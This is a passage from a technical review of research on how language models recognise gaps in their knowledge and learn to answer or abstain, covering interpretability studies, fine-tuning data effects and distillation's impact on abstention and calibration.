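Part of this signal seems to be a kind of name recognition. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then analyzed the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once.

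Across all four categories, some patterns were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity patterns was active for "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while its known-entity counterpart was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The patterns that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers of the network.

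These autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no training as an assistant, yet the patterns they found also controlled abstention in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them without intervention, and nearly all when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" pattern. Abstentions fell sharply when they altered the weights to stop the model from producing the pattern. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

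This is the best evidence that pretraining and fine-tuning teach a model different things. Pretraining taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, probably because the distinction helps to predict text. Fine-tuning then connected that distinction to declining to answer. It could do so because Google's fine-tuning data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage the model to decline when it might otherwise hallucinate.

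Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model from Anthropic. Outside the chat format, they gave it an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it continued with pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. The weights were the same both times, so the habit of declining depended on the chat format that fine-tuning had taught.

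A group of "can't answer" features, internal patterns like those Ferrando and colleagues found, appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let the model reply. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a sport, sometimes chess.

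The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question, because even partial familiarity can suppress abstention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such cases as misfires. Such misfires may also explain why models in the HalluHard tests abstained less on obscure real artworks and papers than on invented ones.

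The account of Claude is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Ten open models that leave part of the signal unused

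*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to act on such a signal, which a few traced prompts can't show. It tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer (as with unsolved problems and future events), the passage provided didn't contain it, or one of the several documents needed to answer was missing.

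Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then calculated:

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

The margin is positive when the model leans towards answering and negative when it leans towards abstaining. Its sign matched what the model did in its full response in 97.6% of cases.

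The AUROC averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one. It ranged from 0.640 for the smallest Llama on reading passages to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on questions with a missing document. Since the margin is calculated from the model's internal state, that state must contain at least this much information about which questions have answers.

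Even so, the margin favored answering on about 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a tendency to answer too much, but their full results show that the opposite error was just as common: the models also leaned towards abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. The balance between the two errors varied widely, even among four models with nearly the same AUROC:

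| | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.82 | 11% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.82 | 24% | 29% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.81 | 32% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 21% | 45% |

Phi-4-mini answered three times as many unanswerable questions as Qwen 3.5 9B, even though its signal was about as good. A different threshold for declining can explain that difference. The threshold can also vary within one model. Llama 3.1 8B declined 29% of the answerable general questions but 74% of the answerable questions that required several documents.

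### Where the answer wins, and what a small addition recovers

A language model adds up the outputs of many components. Some are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and others are blocks that process each position separately. Each contributes to the margin. To find the components behind the decision to answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the 72 to 87 most promising ones in each model a dial that could turn its output down. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the dials and, in a separate run, to close them. They call the components whose dials resisted the commit-abstain circuit. It made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

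Components that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models first build up a preference for answering and then correct it too weakly. That is almost the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining seemed to be the default and recognition had to override it. But the Haiku study traced a few prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions with a different method, so the contrast doesn't establish a difference between closed and open models.

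The component labels also reflect only whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, so a component labeled as promoting abstention may push towards answering on both. Removing either kind of component turned more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. The measured margins are therefore better supported than the interpretation that the model makes an early commitment and a late correction.

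Strengthening the abstaining components mostly lowered the models' threshold for abstaining, without making them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. At up to three times the components' normal strength, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. (The starting rates are slightly higher than those above because they cover only the held-out test questions.)

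Using each component's contribution separately worked better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from these contributions whether a question had an answer, and to abstain when the predicted probability was too low. This policy left the language model unchanged but raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.864. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit gained almost nothing. On two datasets not used to train the policy, the average gain was 6.9 points. That average includes results for two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

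The added policy recovered information that the models had failed to use. Most of the improvement came from answering more, as needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half the questions were unanswerable, so the overall accuracy implies that the share of these the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%.

These experiments can't show which stage of training left the information unused, because all ten models had already been through instruction tuning and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the base versions. Fine-tuning may have only partly linked the signal to abstaining, or later rewards may have moved the threshold. Preference training, which often damages calibration, could have done either. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as a question about a birthday the model never learned. Researchers could find out when the margin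 shifts by measuring it on both kinds of question at each published checkpoint of an open recipe such as Olmo 3.

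## How fine-tuning examples teach a model to answer or to decline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually a developer's first chance to link a model's signal of not knowing to the words "I don't know". It can also teach the model to answer regardless of that signal. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, a Google base model, where Benedict is located. The right answer was Hubbard County, but the model's guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico.

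Suppose a developer uses this question and its correct answer as an SFT example. Training lowers the loss by making "Hubbard County" more probable. The model hasn't stored this fact and needs many passes over the data to memorize it. It can learn much sooner to answer questions of this form with the name of a place, stated without hesitation. Training rewards a specific answer here just as it does for a question about Paris, which the model can answer from memory.

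### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result an intelligent "blind guess". When a model can't tell the answers to unfamiliar examples apart, it can still reduce its loss by learning which responses such examples usually have. The best blind guess is the single distribution of responses, P, that minimizes

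Σ loss(P, target response), summed over the unfamiliar examples.

The blind guess is a specific answer if those examples all have specific answers, and "I don't know" if that is the answer in all of them. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They first tested the idea with multiple-choice questions on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar questions kept that spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's choices approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

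The next experiment used trivia questions and three versions of the training data. As the test questions became less familiar, a model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers, and a model trained to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often. Kang and colleagues trained the third model on the same number of "I don't know" responses but did not match them to the unfamiliar questions. It declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, like the invented Model B in the first section. A model learned when to decline only if its "I don't know" examples matched the gaps in its own knowledge.

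### New facts can displace old ones

Gekhman and colleagues measured a different kind of damage: how training on facts a model doesn't know affects its answers about other facts. They put each question to PaLM 2 with ten prompts, took 17 answers per prompt, and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. By that standard, 36% of the facts in their source data were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered facts outside the training sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

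The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes over the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy was lower. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

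K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. For a set that is half unknown, the formula predicts that learning the unknown half lowers accuracy by about four points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model ended with 55.8% accuracy on test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

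Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to give answers that its own knowledge didn't support. Part of their evidence was that accuracy also fell on types of facts that were not in the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the drop in accuracy in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but found another cause. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points when the training data included unknown facts, and stayed stable when it didn't.

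To find out why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already holds, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers. The model's accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after training on a million realistic names, but by at most four points after training on a million identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily as the invented names became more like real ones in the model's internal representations. If the only problem were a habit of guessing, the form of the names should have made little difference. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already holds.

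This explains how a model loses answers it once had, but not why it tries to answer questions it never could. The test covered only facts the model had known, and it measured accuracy, not abstention. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment is better evidence on abstention. Fine-tuning on unknown facts may therefore both make the model less reliable on some facts it knew and teach it to guess when it doesn't know.

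The number of fine-tuning examples also affects accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Llama 3 models answered factual questions best after only 240 examples. More examples often made their answers less accurate, and with 1,920 examples the results depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts in those examples before fine-tuning.

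### The same effect in ordinary training data

Real SFT data consist of explanations, advice and essays rather than isolated facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) examined 3,468 conversation openings from Open Assistant, a public dataset written by volunteers. A stronger model split each response into claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, wrote five questions. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions had an answer that supported it and no more than two had one that contradicted it.

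The base model couldn't reliably recall about a fifth of these claims, so fine-tuning on even human-written responses would train it to state many things it hadn't reliably learned. Responses written by a stronger model can create the same mismatch, as the next section explains.

Becker and colleagues then changed only the share of known claims in the training responses. Each of three training sets had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of answers, 1,777. They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people:

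| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the biographies written |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The 302 refusals had little effect on these biographies when the other examples taught the model to state things it didn't know. The blind-guess hypothesis could explain this. If the answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main examples of how to respond to unfamiliar material. If the answers also contain unknown claims, they teach the model to respond to such material with specific statements too. The experiment covered only one base model and one dataset, and the answers containing only unknown claims were also somewhat shorter.

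More SFT data didn't solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on the much larger SFT dataset from the open Tülu 3 recipe, it declined one of the 500 biographies. In the open recipe for Olmo 3 7B, nearly all the abstention on this test appeared after SFT. The published SFT checkpoint declined nine biographies, the next checkpoint, after preference training, declined 200, and the one after reinforcement learning declined 229.

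### Writing "I don't know" only where the model fails

The usual remedy starts with testing the base model. A developer asks it each training question several times and compares its answers with the correct one. If the model succeeds, the developer keeps the correct answer in the training data. If it fails, the developer replaces that answer with a statement that the model doesn't know. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of example.

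Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their half-unknown training set. Trained on the original answers with early stopping, the model got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. Trained with "I don't know" as the response to the unknown examples, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined 41. That is seven fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave, which stayed at 61.8%.

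Zhang, Diao and colleagues published an early version of the method in *R-Tuning* (2023). They asked the model each question once and sorted the questions by whether its answer matched the reference. In the main version, every training example kept the correct answer but added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong. Another version replaced the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty.

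A third version needed no reference answers to decide which questions were uncertain. The model answered each question ten times, and Zhang and colleagues calculated

u = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. If all ten agree, u is zero, and it rises as the answers scatter. The half of the questions with the highest u received the "unsure" label. This version usually ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the main version did, but a model that repeats the same mistake ten times would still count as sure.

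R-Tuning made the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA decline 99% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. None of these questions had an answer, so the result doesn't show how often the model would decline questions it could answer well.

Meta built a larger version of the procedure into Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that post-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta took snippets from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled the model's answers without showing it the snippet. Llama 3 also judged the answers. Meta used the results to train the model to answer questions it had knowledge about and decline those it was unsure of.

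Sampling is necessary because a model may be unable to recall a fact that was in its pretraining data. But the procedure didn't make every Llama model cautious. Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever abstained in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

### Why the labels fit only one model

An "I don't know" label of this kind depends on what the tested model knows, so it may be wrong for another model. If a small model can answer 400 of 1,000 questions, a dataset made for it will contain 600 abstentions. Suppose a larger model can answer the same 400 questions and another 200. Training it on that dataset would teach it to decline those 200 questions, even though it can answer them.

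Conversely, a dataset made for the larger model contains 600 answers, 200 of which will teach the small model to state facts it hasn't learned. A shared dataset can thus make one model abstain needlessly and another guess, and it goes out of date whenever a developer switches to a new base model. Becker and colleagues therefore made separate training data for Qwen 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B.

"I don't know" labels can go out of date even while the original model is still training. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. Among questions for which the model had previously given the right option less than half the probability, that probability rose on 69%, though not always enough to make the answer correct. For some questions, an "I don't know"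 label that was right before fine-tuning was wrong afterwards.

Keeping the labels current takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort one dataset of short questions. Labeling long responses also requires extracting and checking each claim, and Becker and colleagues consider their method more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large SFT datasets.

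"I don't know" is as good a response from a large model as from a small one when nobody can answer the question, as with some questions about the future, so developers can share these examples between models. But the examples can't teach a model which answerable questions are beyond its own knowledge.

### Changing one example in forty

A small number of training responses can change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight base models (OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 3 4B) on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data. In each test, they changed 1,600 of the examples (2.5%) and retrained the model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order.

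They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Training on an example moves the model's parameters in a certain direction. If that movement also makes abstaining responses more probable, the example has a positive influence on abstention, and if it makes them less probable, a negative one. The formula is

influence of example z = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

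Here f is the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 separate questions, L(z) is the loss on the example, and ∇ is the direction in which each quantity rises fastest. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and the formula gives less weight to directions where it curves more sharply. The formula estimates the effect of each example without a new training run for each one, although H has to be approximated for models of this size.

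In one example with a negative influence, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them. Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest influence and the 1,600 with the lowest. For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight in training, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. The new responses were either abstentions, drawn from 80 templates, or assurances that the model would comply, drawn from 20.

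Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them as abstentions made every model decline more of the unanswerable test questions:

| Unanswerable questions declined | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-influence examples rewritten | Lowest-influence examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
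| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the same examples as promises to comply lowered abstention. Changes in either direction were generally larger when Luo and colleagues rewrote 3,200 examples and smaller when they rewrote 800. Deletion probably had so little effect because the other 62,400 examples still trained the model to answer, while rewriting added examples of declining, which had been scarce. Filtering bad examples out of a shared dataset may therefore not be enough to restore abstention.

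Luo and colleagues didn't check whether a model knew the answers to the prompts they rewrote. Most of their 300 target questions had no known answer or contained a false premise, and recognizing such questions is simpler than recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge. This may help explain why examples selected with the smallest model usually still worked better than random ones on the other three models. Rewriting the lowest-influence examples lowered the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 68%.

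### Too much abstention, or too little outside the training setting

Training a model to decline the questions it gets wrong can still make it decline far too often. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such training cut the share of questions answered correctly on the trivia dataset TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They trace part of the problem to pairs of similar questions that get opposite labels because the model happened to answer only one correctly. Its internal representations of the two may be almost the same, so learning to decline one can also make it decline the other.

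The facts a model knows only partly are the hardest to label. For 23% of the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' data, PaLM 2's most probable answer was right with some prompts but not others. If the model is asked about such a fact only once during R-Tuning, the label can depend on chance. Yet these facts are valuable as ordinary training examples. After training on them, PaLM 2 answered 70% of comparable test questions correctly, compared with 60% after training only on facts it always got right. Labeling them "I don't know" would discard examples that help the model use what it already knows.

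Researchers have tried to make the labels more precise. Zhu and colleagues kept answers that were correct and consistent, and used "I don't know" only for questions on which the model was wrong, uncertain and not improving during a trial round of training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and keeps only the examples farthest from the boundary between known and unknown. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the two categories with a graded estimate of how well the model knows each answer.

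The method by Becker and colleagues, which removed unknown claims and added refusals where too little remained, also made models decline needlessly. Their Qwen model declined 79% of one set of questions about invented things, up from 51% after ordinary SFT, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. Its biographies contained about half as many supported claims as before.

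A model may also abstain well only in situations that resemble its training. Zhang and colleagues called abstention a "meta-skill" because R-Tuning on five datasets also helped on a sixth. Their tests with a single training dataset were less consistent. On unfamiliar subjects in one of these tests, R-Tuning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning at getting the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to rank right answers above wrong ones, but worse with the 7-billion-parameter version. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the selected examples greatly increased abstention on questions with false premises, but often increased it less than random examples did on questions that lacked necessary context.

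The wording of the prompt can matter even more. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The model learned to abstain only when instructed to, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when the test prompts didn't include the instruction.

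Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also interfere with training it to abstain. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models trained first on safety refusals and then on abstention lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Training in the opposite order taught both behaviors without that loss.

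## What a student model learns from its teacher

A developer has to find out what a model knows to write useful "I don't know" examples for it, and distillation usually skips this step. The student learns from a teacher's responses or token probabilities, which reflect what the teacher knows. Even a teacher that declines exactly when it should can train a student to guess, because the student learns to answer questions that the teacher knows the answer to but the student doesn't.

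### One hundred questions and two knowledge boundaries

Suppose a teacher can answer 70 of 100 questions and declines the other 30. Its student can answer only 40 of those 70 and none of the other 30, and all its guesses are wrong. The student should answer 40 questions and decline 60.

If the student copies the teacher's choices about when to answer, it attempts 70 of the 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. If the developer filtered the teacher's abstentions out of the training data, the student has no examples of declining, so it attempts all 100 and gets 60 wrong.

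| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| Student, declining what it doesn't know | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| Student, copying the teacher's choices | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Student, trained without the abstentions | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% | −20 |

All three students have the same accuracy, so a developer who compares only accuracy can't tell them apart. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that this problem is general in distillation research. Studies report how much of the teacher's score the student keeps, but rarely check whether it also keeps the teacher's calibration or tendency to decline to answer.

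A better teacher makes the problem worse. If the teacher knows T of the 100 questions and the student knows S of those, copying the teacher's choices gives

index = S − (T − S) = 2S − T.

The same student's index falls from 10 to −10 if its teacher can answer 90 questions instead of 70, because the student attempts 20 more questions but can't answer any of them correctly. If the training data contains no abstentions, the index is 2S − 100 regardless of how many questions the teacher can answer.

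This can happen even if the student can't recognize which questions its teacher can answer. The teacher answered 30 of the 60 questions the student doesn't know and declined the other 30. If all 60 look equally unfamiliar to the student, the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues described is an even mix of specific answers and abstentions. The student would still decline about 30 and get about 30 wrong, though the ones it gets wrong wouldn't be the same 30 the teacher answered.

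The example simplifies in two ways. A real student learns some new facts from its teacher's answers, although fine-tuning teaches unfamiliar facts slowly and those facts don't help with other questions. A real student may also know things its teacher doesn't, and if it copies the teacher's abstentions, it declines questions it could have answered correctly. The mismatch disappears if the two models know the same things, or if the answer depends on a document that both can read.

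### Copied outputs and the missing abstentions

Developers often filter a teacher's responses before training a student on them. They compare each final answer with a known solution and keep only the responses that match, so that the student doesn't learn the teacher's mistakes. But "I don't know" matches no known solution, so the filter discards it along with the mistakes. In the example, the filter keeps 70 responses, all of which give a specific answer.

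Other choices can have the same effect. A filter that matches the wording of safety refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", may also catch abstentions that start the same way. If the prompts are easy for a strong teacher, it will rarely decline to answer, even when many of them are too hard for the student.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated their outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual knowledge. The experiments didn't measure abstention, but a student that sounds as sure as its teacher and knows less fits the description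 in the table's last row.

In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) compared small models before and after distillation on questions from BBQ, a test of social bias that describes two people and then asks about one of them. In half of the questions, the description gives no basis for choosing either person, so the right answer is an "unknown" option. Rath fine-tuned each student on 51,760 general prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset, once with a larger model's responses and once, as a control, with Alpaca's own responses. The teachers' responses contained almost no abstentions.

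Before distillation, Google's Gemma 2 2B chose "unknown" on 77% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Distillation from Gemma 2 9B turned 10% to 15% of those abstentions into a choice of one person, depending on the training run, compared with 6% to 10% in the control. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as the student, the corresponding figures were 6.5% after distillation and 2.8% in the control, with one run of each.

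Most of the loss in Gemma therefore came with any fine-tuning on these prompts, and distillation added a few points. However, the control may also amount to distillation, from a different teacher. Rath describes the Alpaca responses as human-written, but an OpenAI model generated the original dataset.

Rath also found that some small models abstain too inconsistently for a test like this. When OLMo 2 1B answered the same questions twice with different random seeds and no training in between, 27% of its "unknown" answers became stereotyped ones. In a single before-and-after comparison, that change would have looked like an effect of distillation.

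The losses on BBQ suggest that a student abstains less often when its training data contains hardly any examples of abstention. BBQ doesn't test the mismatch from the worked example, because the teacher and the student read the same description. If that description doesn't identify the person, neither model should answer.

Adding such examples back doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rath fine-tuned SmolLM2 1.7B, another small open model, on data in which 1% to 7% of the examples were abstentions on BBQ-style questions. Rath then tested it on science questions that all had answers but included an extra option, "Cannot be determined". The original model picked that option 14% of the time, while the retrained versions picked it 63% to 95% of the time, having learned to choose it even when the question had an answer. Without the option, they answered about as accurately as before. Pairing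 each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one reduced the figure to 36% in ordinary fine-tuning, but in distillation it rose to 99%.

The choice of teacher also mattered. Without any added abstentions, SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" on 4% of the science questions after distillation from Mistral 7B and on 30% after distillation from Gemma 2 9B. The student and the prompts were the same, so distillation can move abstention in either direction. After distillation from Gemma, the student's accuracy when it couldn't abstain also fell from 76% to 64%.

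US officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, but the accusations don't show what happened to abstention.

### Whose uncertainty do token probabilities carry?

A copied response shows the student that the teacher wrote "3 July". The teacher's token probabilities also show whether it gave that date 95% or 5%. In distillation from token probabilities, the usual loss at each position is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

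D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two distributions are the same. In principle, then, a student can learn when to be unsure as well as what to write.

But the student learns the teacher's uncertainty. When the teacher knows a birthday and the student doesn't, the student is trained to put 95% probability on one date. It can memorize that date if the question is in the training data. For similar birthdays outside the training data, it has learned only that one date usually deserves high confidence.

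The teacher's confidence may also not match its own accuracy. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that averaged 74.5% confidence on multiple-choice questions but only 44.7% accuracy. A student that matched those probabilities perfectly would copy the 30-point error. The paper proposes training small classifiers on the teacher's internal activations and using their softer predictions as the student's targets. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's activations contain more information about what it knows than its answers do.

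A student's confidence can reflect how often it agrees with its teacher instead of how often it is correct. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities with students that learned only from its most probable token. The second group's confidence was calibrated against the teacher's top choice, while the first group's wasn't. When a student in the second group is 70% confident, its prediction matches the teacher's about 70% of the time. That confidence can still be a poor guide to how often the prediction is true, because the student and teacher can make the same mistake.

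Token probabilities can still be a better training signal than text alone. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), students trained on a teacher's probabilities strayed from the source text less often, in most cases, than students trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But this tests faithfulness to a document, and a model can pass without learning to decline questions it can't answer.

### Why a better-informed teacher penalizes "I don't know"

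In on-policy distillation, where the student writes the responses, developers commonly minimize the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions:

L = E Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₍<t₎) log [q(v | x, y₍<t₎) / p(v | x, y₍<t₎)]

Here x is the question, y₍<t₎ is what the student has written before position t, and E is an average over questions and the student's own responses. Because q comes first, the loss is large wherever the student gives high probability to something the teacher gives very low probability.

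Take a birthday that the student doesn't know, and suppose it rightly starts an abstention with a probability of 80%. To keep the sum short, count only two possible beginnings, abstaining and answering. The teacher knows the date and would abstain with a probability of 1%. The loss at the first position is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.99) ≈ 3.19.

If the teacher didn't know the date either and also abstained with a probability of 80%, the loss would be zero. The student's behavior is the same in both cases and equally justified. But if the teacher knows the date, training pushes the student's probability of abstaining from 80% towards 1%, because nothing in the formula depends on what the student knows.

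If the student starts an answer and then gives a wrong date, the teacher assigns that date a low probability, and the loss penalizes it. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which each update treats the student's text as fixed and compares the two models' distributions one position at a time. The penalty therefore changes which date the student writes once it has begun to answer, but not its decision to answer.

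The direction of the divergence matters too. Return to the 60 questions that the student doesn't know, and assume that it can't tell them apart, so that it must abstain on all of them with the same probability. The teacher abstains with a probability of 90% on the 30 that it doesn't know and 1% on the 30 that it does. Forward KL is lowest when the student takes the average, about 45%. Reverse KL is lowest when the student averages the log-odds instead:

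log [a / (1 − a)] = ½ log(0.9/0.1) + ½ log(0.01/0.99)

This gives an abstention probability, a, of 23%. If the teacher becomes more confident on the questions it can answer, and abstains on them with a probability of only 0.1%, the forward result stays at 45% but the reverse result drops to 9%.

Reverse KL can also favor abstaining. If the teacher abstained 99.9% of the time on questions it didn't know and 1% of the time on the others, the student's best probability of abstaining would be 76%. The loss favors whichever behavior the teacher shows with more certainty, so a teacher trained to decline firmly could pass on more abstention than a simple average would.

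### Calibration and abstention before and after

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case of a better-informed teacher, in which teacher and student are the same model but the teacher's prompt also contains helpful material, such as a worked solution. The student has to answer without that material and state its confidence. The paper proves that if the extra material raises the teacher's chance of success, that chance is on average too high a target for the student's confidence.

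Two methods of this kind, SDFT and SDPO, were tested on Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B. The gap in the table is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Confidence before | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
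| Olmo 3 7B, science | 83.1% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more each time, so models that started out badly overconfident ended up slightly less so. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, but they contradict the paper's conclusion that distillation made overconfidence worse.

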